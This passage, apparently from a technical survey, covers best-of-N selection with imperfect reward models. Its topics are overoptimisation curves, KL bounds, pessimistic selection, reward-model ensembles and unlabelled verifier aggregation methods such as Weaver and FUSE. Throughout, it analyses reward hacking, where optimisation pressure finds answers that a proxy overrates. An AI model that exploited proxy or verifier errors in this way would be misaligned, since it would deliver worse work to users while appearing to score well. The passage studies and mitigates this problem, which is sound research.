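| 10 | 97% | 10% | 88% |
| 32 | almost 100% | 28% | 72% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 63% | 37% |

Early samples mostly add correct answers to the pool. After about ten, nearly every pool has one, so further samples mainly add chances to draw an overrated answer. Ordinary tests would hardly reveal this problem, because this reward model scores the correct solution higher in almost 99% of pairs that contain one correct and one wrong solution.

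Real searches can follow the same curve. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a 3-billion-parameter Llama generator and OASST, a small public reward model. On GSM8K, best-of-N accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports the decline on some datasets but not others, and explains the difference with extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima.

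### How far selection moves from the generator

Researchers often measure the strength of selection by how much it changes the distribution of answers. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, take the logarithm of its probability under best-of-N divided by its probability under the generator, then average over the answers that best-of-N returns. The divergence is at most

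log N − (N − 1)/N

with natural logarithms. To see where this comes from, rank all possible solutions by score and let u be the percentile of the selected one, from 0 to 1. A single sample is equally likely to land at any percentile, so the highest of N has density N uᴺ⁻¹. The average logarithm of that density is log N − (N − 1)/N. It equals 0.64 at N = 4, 5.9 at N = 1,000 and 10.0 at N = 60,000.

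Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula, which earlier papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the divergence. If a generator has just two equally likely outputs, for example, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large N is. The formula is nearly exact when repeated outputs are rare, as they usually are among long written solutions.

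### The overoptimisation curve of 2022

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, made the first careful measurements of the decline, with models from the GPT-3 family. Human judgments were too expensive, so a 6-billion-parameter reward model served as the "gold" standard and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, selected answers with the proxies and checked the gold scores. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

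R = d(α − βd)

This formula rises to a peak at d = α/(2β) and then falls. It was chosen using data up to N = 1,000 and then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. That sixtyfold increase in samples raises d by only 30%, so the decline with N is gradual. Larger proxies had a smaller β and therefore lost less to overoptimisation.

Normally distributed noise cannot explain the fall, because under the formula for expected quality a higher score always means higher quality on average. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Their prompts were general instructions, not mathematics problems. The gold standard was also a model, so the experiment does not measure any difference between the gold score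 and what people want.

An update from 2026 links the safe amount of selection to the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. Since K grows like log N, this suggests raising N no faster than roughly in proportion to M. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, choosing the best N up to 8,192 for each proxy. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain and M itself only 57.1%. Log M without the square root did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the data support very slow growth better than they support the exact formula.

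### When decline is inevitable

Khalaf and colleagues define reward hacking for any selection method with an adjustable setting, such as N, where raising the setting increases both the average score and the KL divergence. Hacking occurs if true quality falls once the setting passes some value, which they call the hacking threshold, while the average score and KL divergence keep rising.

Let t(u) be the average true quality of solutions at score percentile u. The expected quality of best-of-N is then

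f(N) = ∫ t(u) N uᴺ⁻¹ du

with u running from 0 to 1. As N grows, the weight moves towards the highest percentiles, so what happens there decides the outcome. If quality falls as the score approaches its maximum, best-of-N must eventually get worse. Khalaf and colleagues describe four patterns:

| Quality at the lowest scores | Quality at the highest scores | Effect of raising N |
|---|---|---|
| rises with score | rises with score | steady improvement |
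| rises with score | falls with score | improvement, then decline |
| falls with score | rises with score | decline, then improvement |
| falls with score | falls with score | immediate decline |

They also state a theorem that f has at most one turning point, whatever the shape of t. This is too strong. If the top hundredth of the 1% of overrated answers in the earlier example were correct, accuracy would reach 88% at N = 10, drop to 8% at N = 300 and rise to nearly 100% at N = 100,000. The theorem does hold if t has at most one turning point.

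HedgeTune, their remedy, looks for the setting at which the slope of f is zero. For best-of-N this means solving

∫ t(u) (1 + N ln u) uᴺ⁻¹ du = 0

The program takes a batch of solutions with proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, solves the equation numerically and rounds the resulting N. In a toy example, t(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled to a maximum of 1. Expected quality rises from 0.19 at N = 1 to 0.68 at N = 12 or 13, then falls to 0.27 at N = 100.

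HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-N, which draws one of the N candidates at random with probability proportional to exp(λs), where s is the candidate's score. At λ = 0 the scores have no effect, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N. In one test, the researchers altered a reward model so that it misranked only its top 5% of answers. From about N = 50, the tuned soft version achieved roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N.

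The researchers also trained 44-million-parameter reward models on preferences from a larger reward model and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. They found the peak in answer quality by tuning N, and tuning λ kept quality close to that peak as N grew. Reward hacking was more pronounced when they flipped 25% of the training labels or used less training data. For some reward models, any selection by score lowered quality, so the best setting was to ignore the scores.

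HedgeTune needs true scores for its calibration batch. If the batch contains mathematics problems with known answers, a developer could instead use it to measure accuracy at several values of N and pick the best value. Both methods choose a setting based on average performance, so it may be wrong for an individual question.

### When best-of-N is optimal

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask how close any selection method can get to ideal answers with an imperfect reward model. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the generator's ordinary samples. Let C be the average ratio of the ideal answers' ideal probability to their probability under the generator, which measures how much more likely those answers must become. If 10% of solutions are correct and the ideal is to return only those, each must become ten times as likely, so C = 10. The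 paper calls C "coverage", but it is different from Pass@N.

With quality on a scale from 0 to 1 and constants left out, best-of-N falls short of the ideal by at most

C log(1/ε) / N + √(N ε²)

The first term shrinks as good answers turn up. The second grows because best-of-N can make any answer up to N times as likely as before, including those with the largest scoring errors. Suppose a reward model is perfect except on one sample in 400, where it is completely wrong. Then ε is 0.05, and the second term is 0.1 at N = 4 and 0.5 at N = 100. These are worst-case values, since 100 samples contain such an error only 22% of the time.

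No method can guarantee a shortfall much below √(C ε²). Best-of-N comes close to this limit if no ideal answer needs a much larger boost than the others and N is about C log(1/ε), which is about 30 for C = 10 and ε = 0.05. If a few ideal answers need a far larger boost, the shortfall can be proportional to ε^(2/3) even with the best N. Ignoring constants, that is 0.046 instead of 0.01 for ε = 0.01.

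Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, does not always take the top answer. It gives each response the weight

w = max(0, (s − c)/β)

where β sets the degree of caution and the program chooses the cutoff c so that the weights average 1. It then accepts responses at random in proportion to their weights. For scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, β = 0.1 gives the top two probabilities of 87.5% and 12.5% and excludes the rest. At β = 0.5 the four probabilities are 42.5%, 27.5%, 22.5% and 7.5%.

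The weights limit how much more likely any answer can become, and this limit depends on β, not N. With the right β, the method guarantees a shortfall of at most about √(C ε²), even as N grows. Actual quality may still decline if it starts above the guaranteed level. Choosing β from the theory requires knowing C and ε, so in practice developers have to tune it.

The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to Phi-3-Mini, a small generator, answering without selection. Best-of-N used 8,192 samples.

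| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| GEMMA-RM, 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| LLAMA-RM, 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| ARMO-RM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

The pessimistic method clearly helps only with the weakest reward model on GSM8K. Most of the other differences are within the uncertainty, even though the researchers tuned its β but did not tune N for best-of-N. Huang and colleagues expected little difference here because every correct answer needs the same boost on right-or-wrong tasks. They expect a larger benefit when grading also covers proof quality.

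*From Curiosity to Caution* criticises this method as too conservative because it holds back all unusual answers, including good ones. Its alternative trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers, then subtracts a penalty from the score when the prediction is poor. On GSM8K, this raised accuracy at N = 512 from 71.5% to 81.1%. On BIG-Bench Hard, ignoring the reward model's score and picking the answer with the smallest penalty gave 22.1%, compared with 11.0% for the combined score, so including the reward model's score made the selection worse there.

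How well best-of-N performs also depends on the measure. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) replace expected quality with win rate, the share of comparisons that the selected answer wins. They prove that earlier alternatives to best-of-N are suboptimal by this measure. Best-of-N is still vulnerable to reward hacking, and they propose a variant that provably eliminates this problem.

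### Averaging removes noise but not bias

If a program averages four independent scores for each candidate, the standard deviation of the noise halves. The good candidate's lead grows from two standard deviations to four, and it beats all seven rivals over 98% of the time instead of 71%. The scores need to come from separately sampled written checks or an ensemble of different models, because a score-only model returns the same number each time it scores the same text.

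Averaging several scores reduces noise but not bias, so it can make a wrong choice more likely. Suppose one bad candidate has a bias of 3, so its scores average 3 while the good candidate's average 2. With one score each, the good candidate ranks higher 24% of the time because of noise. With four scores each, this falls to 8%, and it approaches zero as the number of scores grows.

An error that one model makes every time can still average out if other models make different errors, but it persists if they share it. A preference for fluent writing is a plausible example of a shared error. *Whether or Where?* (2026) reports that, on the PRM-BiasBench benchmark, process reward models can still give high scores to fluent steps with corrupted content.

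## Ensembles of similar reward models

The simplest kind of ensemble consists of several reward models with the same design and task. Developers train each member separately, changing the random seed, the training data or the pretrained network it starts from, and then combine the members' scores for each candidate. Disagreement between members gives a rough estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty due to what a reward model has not learned. But members with similar training tend to make similar mistakes, which limits the value of both the combined score and the uncertainty estimate.

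### Three rules for combining scores

Suppose K members give a candidate the scores s₁ to s_K, with mean m. The spread is their standard deviation, the square root of the average of (sⱼ − m)². The usual rules are:

- Mean: m
- Minimum: the lowest of the K scores
- Spread-penalised mean: m − λ × spread, where λ sets the size of the penalty

The table applies them to three invented candidates, with λ = 1.

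| Candidate | Scores from four members | Mean | Minimum | Spread-penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| C | 0.65, 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The mean picks A, the minimum picks C and the spread-penalised mean picks B. With λ below about 0.29 the penalised rule would also pick A, and with λ above about 1.15 it would pick C. The minimum and the penalised mean avoid a mistake if the one member that scores A low is right, but they reject the best candidate if it is wrong.

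Taking the minimum also requires scores on a common scale. Many reward models learn from pairs of answers, with a training loss that depends only on the difference between the two scores. One member may therefore score every answer to a question five points lower than the others do. This does not change which answer has the highest mean, but the minimum always comes from that member. To prevent this, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

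### How much averaging helps

Suppose each member's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation r. The variance of the average error is the sum of K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, divided by K²:

[Kσ² + K(K − 1)rσ²] / K² = σ² × (r + (1 − r)/K)

More members shrink only the second term. However large K becomes, a variance of rσ² remains.

In the previous section's example, a good candidate leads a bad one by two standard deviations of the noise in a single score. With four members and r = 0.5, the variance of the average error falls from 1 to 0.625. The difference between the two average scores then has a variance of 1.25, so the good candidate ranks first with probability Φ(2/√1.25), or 96%. The last column gives this probability when there are seven bad candidates instead of one.

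| Members (r = 0.5) | Variance of the average error | Correct choice, one rival | Correct choice, seven rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 92% | 71% |
| 4 | 0.625 | 96% | 84% |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 98% | 89% |

The four independent scores in the previous section gave over 98% against seven rivals. As in that case, averaging does not reduce a bias that all members share.

Dividing σ² by the variance of the average error gives the number of independent members that would do equally well:

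K / (1 + (K − 1)r)

Four members whose errors have a pairwise correlation of r = 0.5 are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and adding more members can't raise this number above two. Real ensembles may be about this redundant. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, measured an effective size of about 1.5 for four reward models, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. The true correlation may be lower, because they had to measure the errors against another learned model's scores, and noise in those scores looks like an error that all members share.

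Studies of language models as judges count wrong verdicts instead of errors in a score, and they report similar figures. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were worth about two independent ones, and that the panel was not meaningfully better than its best member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, 21 judge configurations had an average error correlation of 0.36 and were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The SynthAVE panel did, however, beat each of its members.

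### The first experiments, in 2023

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment, this time with ensembles. A 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model again stood in for human judgment, and the generator had 1.4 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five members, which had 44 million parameters each in the main tests. The members were trained on the same data and differed only in the seed, which set the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. In some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the preference labels, because human labellers often disagree at about that rate.

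The researchers selected the best of up to 12,500 answers to general instructions. Compared with the average result for single members, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. A reward score has no natural zero, so it is hard to tell from these percentages how much the answers improved. How the gold score changed as the number of answers grew is more informative. With noisy labels, it eventually declined under the mean rule, but the researchers saw no decline under the minimum or under a penalty of 0.5 times the variance. Four members did noticeably better than three, while a fifth added little.

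Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and also varied the pretraining. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, which determined both the starting weights and the sample of text. They fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles of five members that shared one pretraining with ensembles of five members pretrained separately.

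The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the selected answer beat an ordinary sample from the generator, according to a larger reward model. All the ensembles use the mean. The program chose among 64 summaries of Reddit posts or 32 replies from an assistant.

| Task and member size | Single model | Same pretraining | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
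| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Replies, 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Replies, 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Replies, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

The larger reward model was trained on the same preferences as the members, so it could share their errors. As a check, the researchers had a separate language model, PaLM 2, compare the answers selected by the largest members. Both kinds of ensemble again beat single models. Ensembles with different pretraining did significantly better than those with shared pretraining on summaries but not on replies.

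The choice of rule mattered less than in the work of Coste and colleagues. On summaries, ensembles of 3-billion-parameter members with different pretraining reached 90.0% with the mean, 89.5% with the spread-penalised mean and 88.3% with the minimum. The cautious rules were slightly ahead only on summaries with the smallest members. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because choosing among 64 answers is much weaker selection than choosing among 12,500. The KL divergence is at most 3.2 for 64 answers and 8.4 for 12,500, by the formula from the previous section.

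### Why different pretraining helped

On ordinary test pairs for these two tasks, the 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. They differed much more on the answers selected as best. Pairs of the largest models picked the same summary out of 64 in 43% of cases if they came from the same pretraining run, and in 26% if they did not.

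Before selection, the largest reward models gave summaries an average score of 0.67. The highest-scoring of 64 summaries got 2.88 from the model that selected it, 2.63 from models with the same pretraining and 2.35 from the rest. The gain was therefore 89% as large when scored by models that shared the selecting model's pretraining, and 76% as large when scored by the others. Part of the overestimate comes from the pretrained network, so ensemble members fine-tuned from the same network with different seeds tend to share it.

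A likely reason is that fine-tuning builds on features the network already has. The preference data don't determine which features should count for unusual answers, so members that start from the same network end up relying on the same ones. In the variance formula, different pretraining lowers r, whereas adding another fine-tuning run mainly raises K.

Later work supports this explanation. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama and Gemma, two families of open language models, with the same preferences and settings. They used these models to score single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama versions ranked words about achievement and freedom higher, while the Gemma versions favoured words about love and relationships. The gap narrowed early in training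 and then stopped closing. In their experiments, reducing it substantially took about 100,000 preference pairs, and models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models also slightly favour text from their own base model, whatever preference data they learned from. Neither study tested ensembles or the correctness of reasoning, but both found errors that ensemble members with the same base model would share.

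### Errors that every member shares

Some errors remained even when the ensemble members were pretrained differently. Eisenstein and colleagues also used their ensembles as the reward in reinforcement learning, which changed the generator much more than selection did. The assistant began to write about half of its replies as lists, compared with about 8% of the replies in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. In a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers. Training with a single member as the reward led to similar changes, so averaging the members' rewards did not help.

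The members' disagreement gave little warning. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that members disagree mostly about borderline cases and may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction on answers far from their training data. Afrin and Shihab prove a more general limit. If every member overrates an answer by the same amount, its scores are identical to those of an answer that really is that much better. Telling the two apart requires evidence beyond the scores, such as a known answer.

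Low disagreement can even accompany a worse average. With equal variances and no constant offsets between members, the average squared spread is

σ² × (1 − r)(K − 1)/K

The expected squared spread and the variance of the average error always add up to σ². For four members with σ² = 1, raising the error correlation r from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the expected squared spread from 0.375 to 0.075 and raises the variance of the average error from 0.625 to 0.925.

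Current reward models share some known errors. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*, four of them near the top of a public ranking at the time. All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer contained such a phrase, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The effect of length varied between models. An older model favoured long solutions to GSM8K problems, while several newer ones penalised them, apparently because their developers had overcorrected. An ensemble of old and new models might cancel the length bias, but it would keep the preference for confident answers.

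Afrin and Shihab compared rules for combining five reward models, using 32 solutions to each of 120 GSM8K math problems. Only 3% of the generator's solutions were correct, so a perfect selector could have solved only 44 problems. Selecting by mean score solved 12, and the best single model, chosen using other problems, solved nine. No other rule solved more than 13. The full ensemble beat the single models by an average of 2.8 percentage points, which was barely distinguishable from zero. With so few correct solutions, the test could not have detected a small difference between rules.

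### Repeated judgments by one model

According to *RewardUQ* (2026), ensembles are the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. They take a lot of compute, because K members need K training runs and K scores per candidate. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave a single network three output layers, which recovered much of the benefit of a full ensemble in training. Since the three outputs use the same features, their errors are probably highly correlated.

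A process reward model that writes out its checks offers a further option, because sampling it again can produce a different verdict. Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, sampled ten checks of each step from a 72-billion-parameter language model. If p is the average probability of an error over the ten checks, the uncertainty is the entropy

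H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is largest, at 0.69, when p = 0.5, and falls to 0.33 at p = 0.1 or 0.9.

They tested the measure on 1,152 steps from PRM800K, of which 129 contained errors. A wrong verdict by the judge had higher entropy than a right one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is a modest result, and the judge was weak. Its verdicts were right 77.4% of the time, while accepting every step would have been right 88.9% of the time but found no errors.

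Ye and colleagues also split the entropy into two parts. The average entropy of the ten separate verdicts measures the uncertainty within each check, and the remainder measures disagreement between checks. An entropy of 0.69 is all disagreement if five checks give an error a probability of 1 and five give it 0, but all within-check uncertainty if every check gives it 0.5. Ye and colleagues treat the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, and it predicted wrong verdicts almost as well as the total entropy did. But all ten checks come from the same weights, so if the model has learned a false rule and applies it every time, the entropy is zero despite the mistake.

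### Penalising unfamiliar answers

The "caution" method from *From Curiosity to Caution*, which the previous section introduced, measures unfamiliarity instead of disagreement. Yu and colleagues trained its small network on the generator's own samples for GSM8K training questions, which need no labels. If T is the vector of the reward model's internal features for a new answer, P the network's prediction of it and s the answer's reward, the program selects the answer with the highest

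s − λ‖P − T‖²

The squared distance is small for answers like those in training and large for unusual ones. In principle, this can catch an unusual-looking answer that every member of an ensemble would overrate, but not an ordinary-looking mistake. It adds about as much computation as one more reward score per answer.

The choice of features matters. On GSM8K with 512 samples, the best accuracy was 81.0% when the small network learned to predict the reward model's features, with 80% of the weight on the penalty, and 74.9% when it learned to predict a random network's features. Larger predictors matched the reward model's features better but selected slightly worse answers, probably because they could also predict the features of unusual answers. The penalty also raised accuracy on the harder problems of MATH-500 from 8.5% to 10.1%, even though the small network was trained only on GSM8K.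 Selecting by the penalty alone gave 11.9%.

Two examples suggest that some of the gain may come from removing answers in the wrong format. The reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. A short, correct solution to another problem rose from 976th to first. The correct solution gave its answer in the format that the question asked for, and the wrong one did not. This benefit would be smaller for a generator that always follows the format.

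### Pessimism in the final choice

The minimum, the spread penalty and caution are all forms of pessimism, since they lower a candidate's score when there is reason to doubt it. The argument for pessimism in a final choice is that accepting a wrong solution is worse than rejecting a correct one, because the program may return the wrong solution, whereas the generator may write another correct one. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) shows this for a verifier that only accepts or rejects. Rejecting correct solutions lowers the chance that any one sample succeeds, but drawing more samples makes up for this.

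Suppose 30% of a generator's solutions are correct. The program returns a random accepted solution, or any solution if the verifier rejects them all. The table compares a lenient verifier with a strict one.

| Verifier | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions accepted | Accuracy, 4 samples | Accuracy, 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10% | 90% | 65% | 79% |
| Strict | 2% | 50% | 56% | 87% |

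The strict verifier too often rejects all the candidates when there are only four, but with 16 it nearly always accepts at least one, and what it accepts is usually right. Pessimism is therefore more useful when the generator produces many candidates. Wrong rejections do more harm in a search that discards unfinished solutions, because the search may never return to a good prefix.

The calculation assumes that the verifier's mistakes on different samples are independent. A penalty on unfamiliar answers violates this assumption when a problem requires an unusual method, because all the correct solutions are then penalized. More samples do not help, and the program returns a familiar wrong answer. Average accuracy on GSM8K hardly reflects this harm, because ordinary methods solve nearly all of its problems. The harm is likely to be greater on research problems and difficult proofs, where a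 good solution may not resemble anything in the training data.

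## Weighted combinations of different verifiers

A developer may have different kinds of verifiers, such as reward models trained on different data, process reward models and language models prompted as judges. These are less likely to make the same mistakes than near-identical reward models are. But their scores use different scales, and some are much more accurate than others. A weighted combination gives the more accurate verifiers more influence, but it is hard to tell which ones those are when few labelled examples exist.

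### Where a plain average fails

The first obstacle to combining verifiers is that their scores differ in scale. In *Multi-Agent Verification*, Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025) point out that reward models trained on different data produce scores that are not comparable. If one model's scores run from −20 to 20 and a judge returns 0 or 1, the judge has almost no effect on their average.

Rescaling fixes that, but it doesn't correct for poor verifiers. In the example from the earlier sections, a good candidate leads a bad one by two standard deviations of the noise in a single score, and one verifier ranks the pair correctly 92% of the time. Averaging its scores with those of four verifiers that produce only noise of the same size lowers this to 74%.

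Saad-Falcon and colleagues had 33 openly available reward models and judges score 100 solutions per question from Llama 3.3 70B. On three sets of questions, the best verifier was 27 to 32 percentage points more accurate than the worst. Combining the verifiers with weights learned from labels beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points. These gains are an upper bound, because the researchers fitted the weights using labels from the same questions they tested on.

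With labels for only 1% of the questions, accuracy dropped by about 20% on average. On MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, that leaves five labelled questions, which are too few to set the 33 weights that logistic regression learns, one per verifier. Logistic regression reached 70.5% there, compared with 78.0% for returning the first sample.

### Preparing the scores

Weaver, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues published in 2025 and revised in August 2026, needs only a few labels because it learns mostly from how the verifiers' verdicts agree. It first puts every verifier's scores on the same scale:

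s′ = (s − min) / (max − min)

Rescaling scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1 turns −4, 2 and 8 into 0, 0.5 and 1. For reward models, the researchers instead mapped the 5th percentile to 0 and the 95th to 1, which prevents a few extreme scores from squeezing the rest into a narrow range.

A score of 0.8 can still mean different things from different verifiers, so Weaver next converts each score to a verdict, accept or reject, using the labelled questions to choose the threshold. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy was 83.5% with a fixed threshold of 0.5, 87.0% with labels for 1% of the questions and 90.4% with labels for 5%. More labels brought no further gain. Converting scores to verdicts loses information. When labels were plentiful, logistic regression did 2.9 to 6.4 points better on the original scores than on the verdicts.

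Weaver then drops verifiers that accept nearly everything or nearly nothing, using a rule that depends on the share of correct solutions. If that share is between 20% and 80%, Weaver drops verifiers whose acceptance rate is outside that range. If fewer than 20% of solutions are correct, it drops only verifiers that accept more than 80%, and if more than 80% are correct, it drops only those that accept less than 20%. On MATH-500, where 78% of the solutions are correct, dropping the most lenient verifiers lowered accuracy from 90.4% to 83.4%, while dropping the harshest raised it to 93.4%.

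In *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026) tested Weaver on a different task and found that its success depended heavily on the filter. They had GPT-5.4 write small programs that check whether a room plan or poster matches its description. Weaver failed with its own filter, but worked after the researchers also checked each program against about ten labelled layouts and removed programs that performed badly, especially those that rejected good layouts. It then generally beat a majority vote of the programs, logistic regression and the single best program.

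### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Weaver describes each verifier by the share of correct solutions it accepts, a, and the share of wrong solutions it accepts, b. To estimate these rates without labels, it assumes conditional independence, meaning that one verifier's verdict doesn't help predict another's once we know whether the solution is correct. Under this assumption, two verifiers can agree more often than chance only because both verdicts depend on correctness.

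If π is the share of correct solutions, verifiers i and j both accept a solution with probability

π aᵢ aⱼ + (1 − π) bᵢ bⱼ

Subtracting the product of their overall acceptance rates, which is how often they would both accept by coincidence, leaves the excess agreement

cᵢⱼ = π(1 − π)(aᵢ − bᵢ)(aⱼ − bⱼ)

Three verifiers give three such equations for three unknown gaps, so

(a₁ − b₁)² = c₁₂ c₁₃ / (c₂₃ π(1 − π))

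Take three verifiers with invented rates, and suppose half of all solutions are correct.

| Verifier | Accepts correct solutions | Accepts wrong solutions | Accepts overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| B | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| C | 60% | 50% | 55% |

We can identify the best verifier from the excess agreement, but not from the overall acceptance rates, which are identical. The excess agreement is 0.0875 for A and B, 0.0175 for A and C, and 0.0125 for B and C. For A, the formula gives a squared gap of 0.49, so its two rates differ by 0.7. Since A accepts 55% overall, its rates must be 0.9 and 0.2.

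The square root could also be −0.7. Three verifiers that all mistook wrong solutions for correct ones would produce the same pattern of agreement, so the method has to assume that most verifiers are better than chance, which is another reason to drop weak ones first. Weaver takes π from the labelled questions and fits all the verifiers together, adjusting their rates until the predicted agreement matches the observed agreement.

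Bayes' rule then gives the odds that a solution is correct. They start at π/(1 − π), which is 1 here. Each verifier that accepts the solution multiplies the odds by a/b, and each one that rejects it multiplies them by (1 − a)/(1 − b).

If A accepts solution X while B and C reject it, the odds that X is correct are 4.5 × 0.286 × 0.8 = 1.03, or a probability of 51%. If A rejects solution Y while B and C accept it, the odds that Y is correct are 0.125 × 2.67 × 1.2 = 0.40, or 29%. Weaver returns X, although Y has two of the three votes.

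### When verifiers share mistakes

Conditional independence is a strong assumption, and the calculation is sensitive to it. If the list contains verifier B twice, its factor counts twice, which lowers X to 23% and raises Y to 52%. The choice switches to Y even though the duplicate adds no new information.

Weaver's list of verifiers has this problem because it includes some process reward models more than once, with their step scores reduced to the lowest, the highest or the mean. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an average correlation of only 0.02 to 0.04 between verifiers' scores, but a low average can hide large correlations between individual pairs. In *FUSE*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked at correct and wrong solutions separately in the same data and found large correlations between reward models, some positive and some negative.

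Shared mistakes also limit what more checks can achieve. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) considers a chain of checks that a solution must pass one after another. The wrong solutions that survive the early checks are mostly those that the later ones will miss too. If p₀ is the share of correct solutions at the start and β the share of wrong ones that no check ever catches, the share of correct solutions after any number of checks is at most

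p₀ / (p₀ + (1 − p₀)β)

With p₀ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, this limit is 91%.

Lee, Ma and colleagues tested a method that relies on independence throughout, the "spectral" method that Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger published in 2015. It estimates each verifier's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among the verifiers, much as in the example, and then computes weights that are nearly optimal if all the verifiers are conditionally independent. It did worse than a plain average in 7 of 10 settings.

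Agreement between verifiers is not good evidence of accuracy by itself. Verifiers that make the same mistakes agree often, so a method that weights verifiers by agreement overrates them and also counts their shared verdict several times. A plain average counts it several times too, but gives it no extra weight. Anyone who estimates weights without labels should check that they beat equal weights, because weights that are optimal in theory can do worse when the theory's assumptions are false.

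Weaver makes the same assumption, yet it beat the plain average in eight of those ten settings, tied in one and lost in one. Its labels and filter probably explain this. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that converting scores to verdicts and dropping some verifiers both made the remaining verifiers less dependent on one another.

Another option is to penalise dependence directly. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) weights each judge by its competence, then lowers that weight if the judge behaves much like the other judges or like the generator whose answers it is judging. The second penalty matters because a judge that resembles the generator may miss the generator's mistakes.

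### A test for dependence that needs no labels

FUSE (Fully Unsupervised Score Ensembling) uses no labels. It assumes only that any three verifiers are conditionally independent, and it searches for thresholds that make this assumption closer to true.

The test uses averages over triplets. For each solution, take how far each of three verdicts lies from that verifier's average, multiply the three deviations, and average the products over all solutions. Call the result tᵢⱼₖ. If the three verifiers are conditionally independent,

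tᵢⱼₖ / cᵢⱼ = (1 − 2π)(aₖ − bₖ)

The right-hand side depends only on verifier k, so the ratio should be the same for every pair i and j. If 40% of solutions are correct and k's two rates differ by 0.5, for example, the ratio should always be 0.1. If the ratio varies between pairs, some of the verifiers must be dependent. A constant ratio does not prove independence, but the test requires only the verdicts.

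FUSE gives each verifier its own threshold and adjusts the thresholds one at a time to make these ratios vary as little as possible. It then estimates the verifiers' rates from the pairwise and triplet averages. The same averages also give the share of correct solutions, which Weaver has to take from labels. By default, FUSE drops verifiers that appear to be worse than chance.

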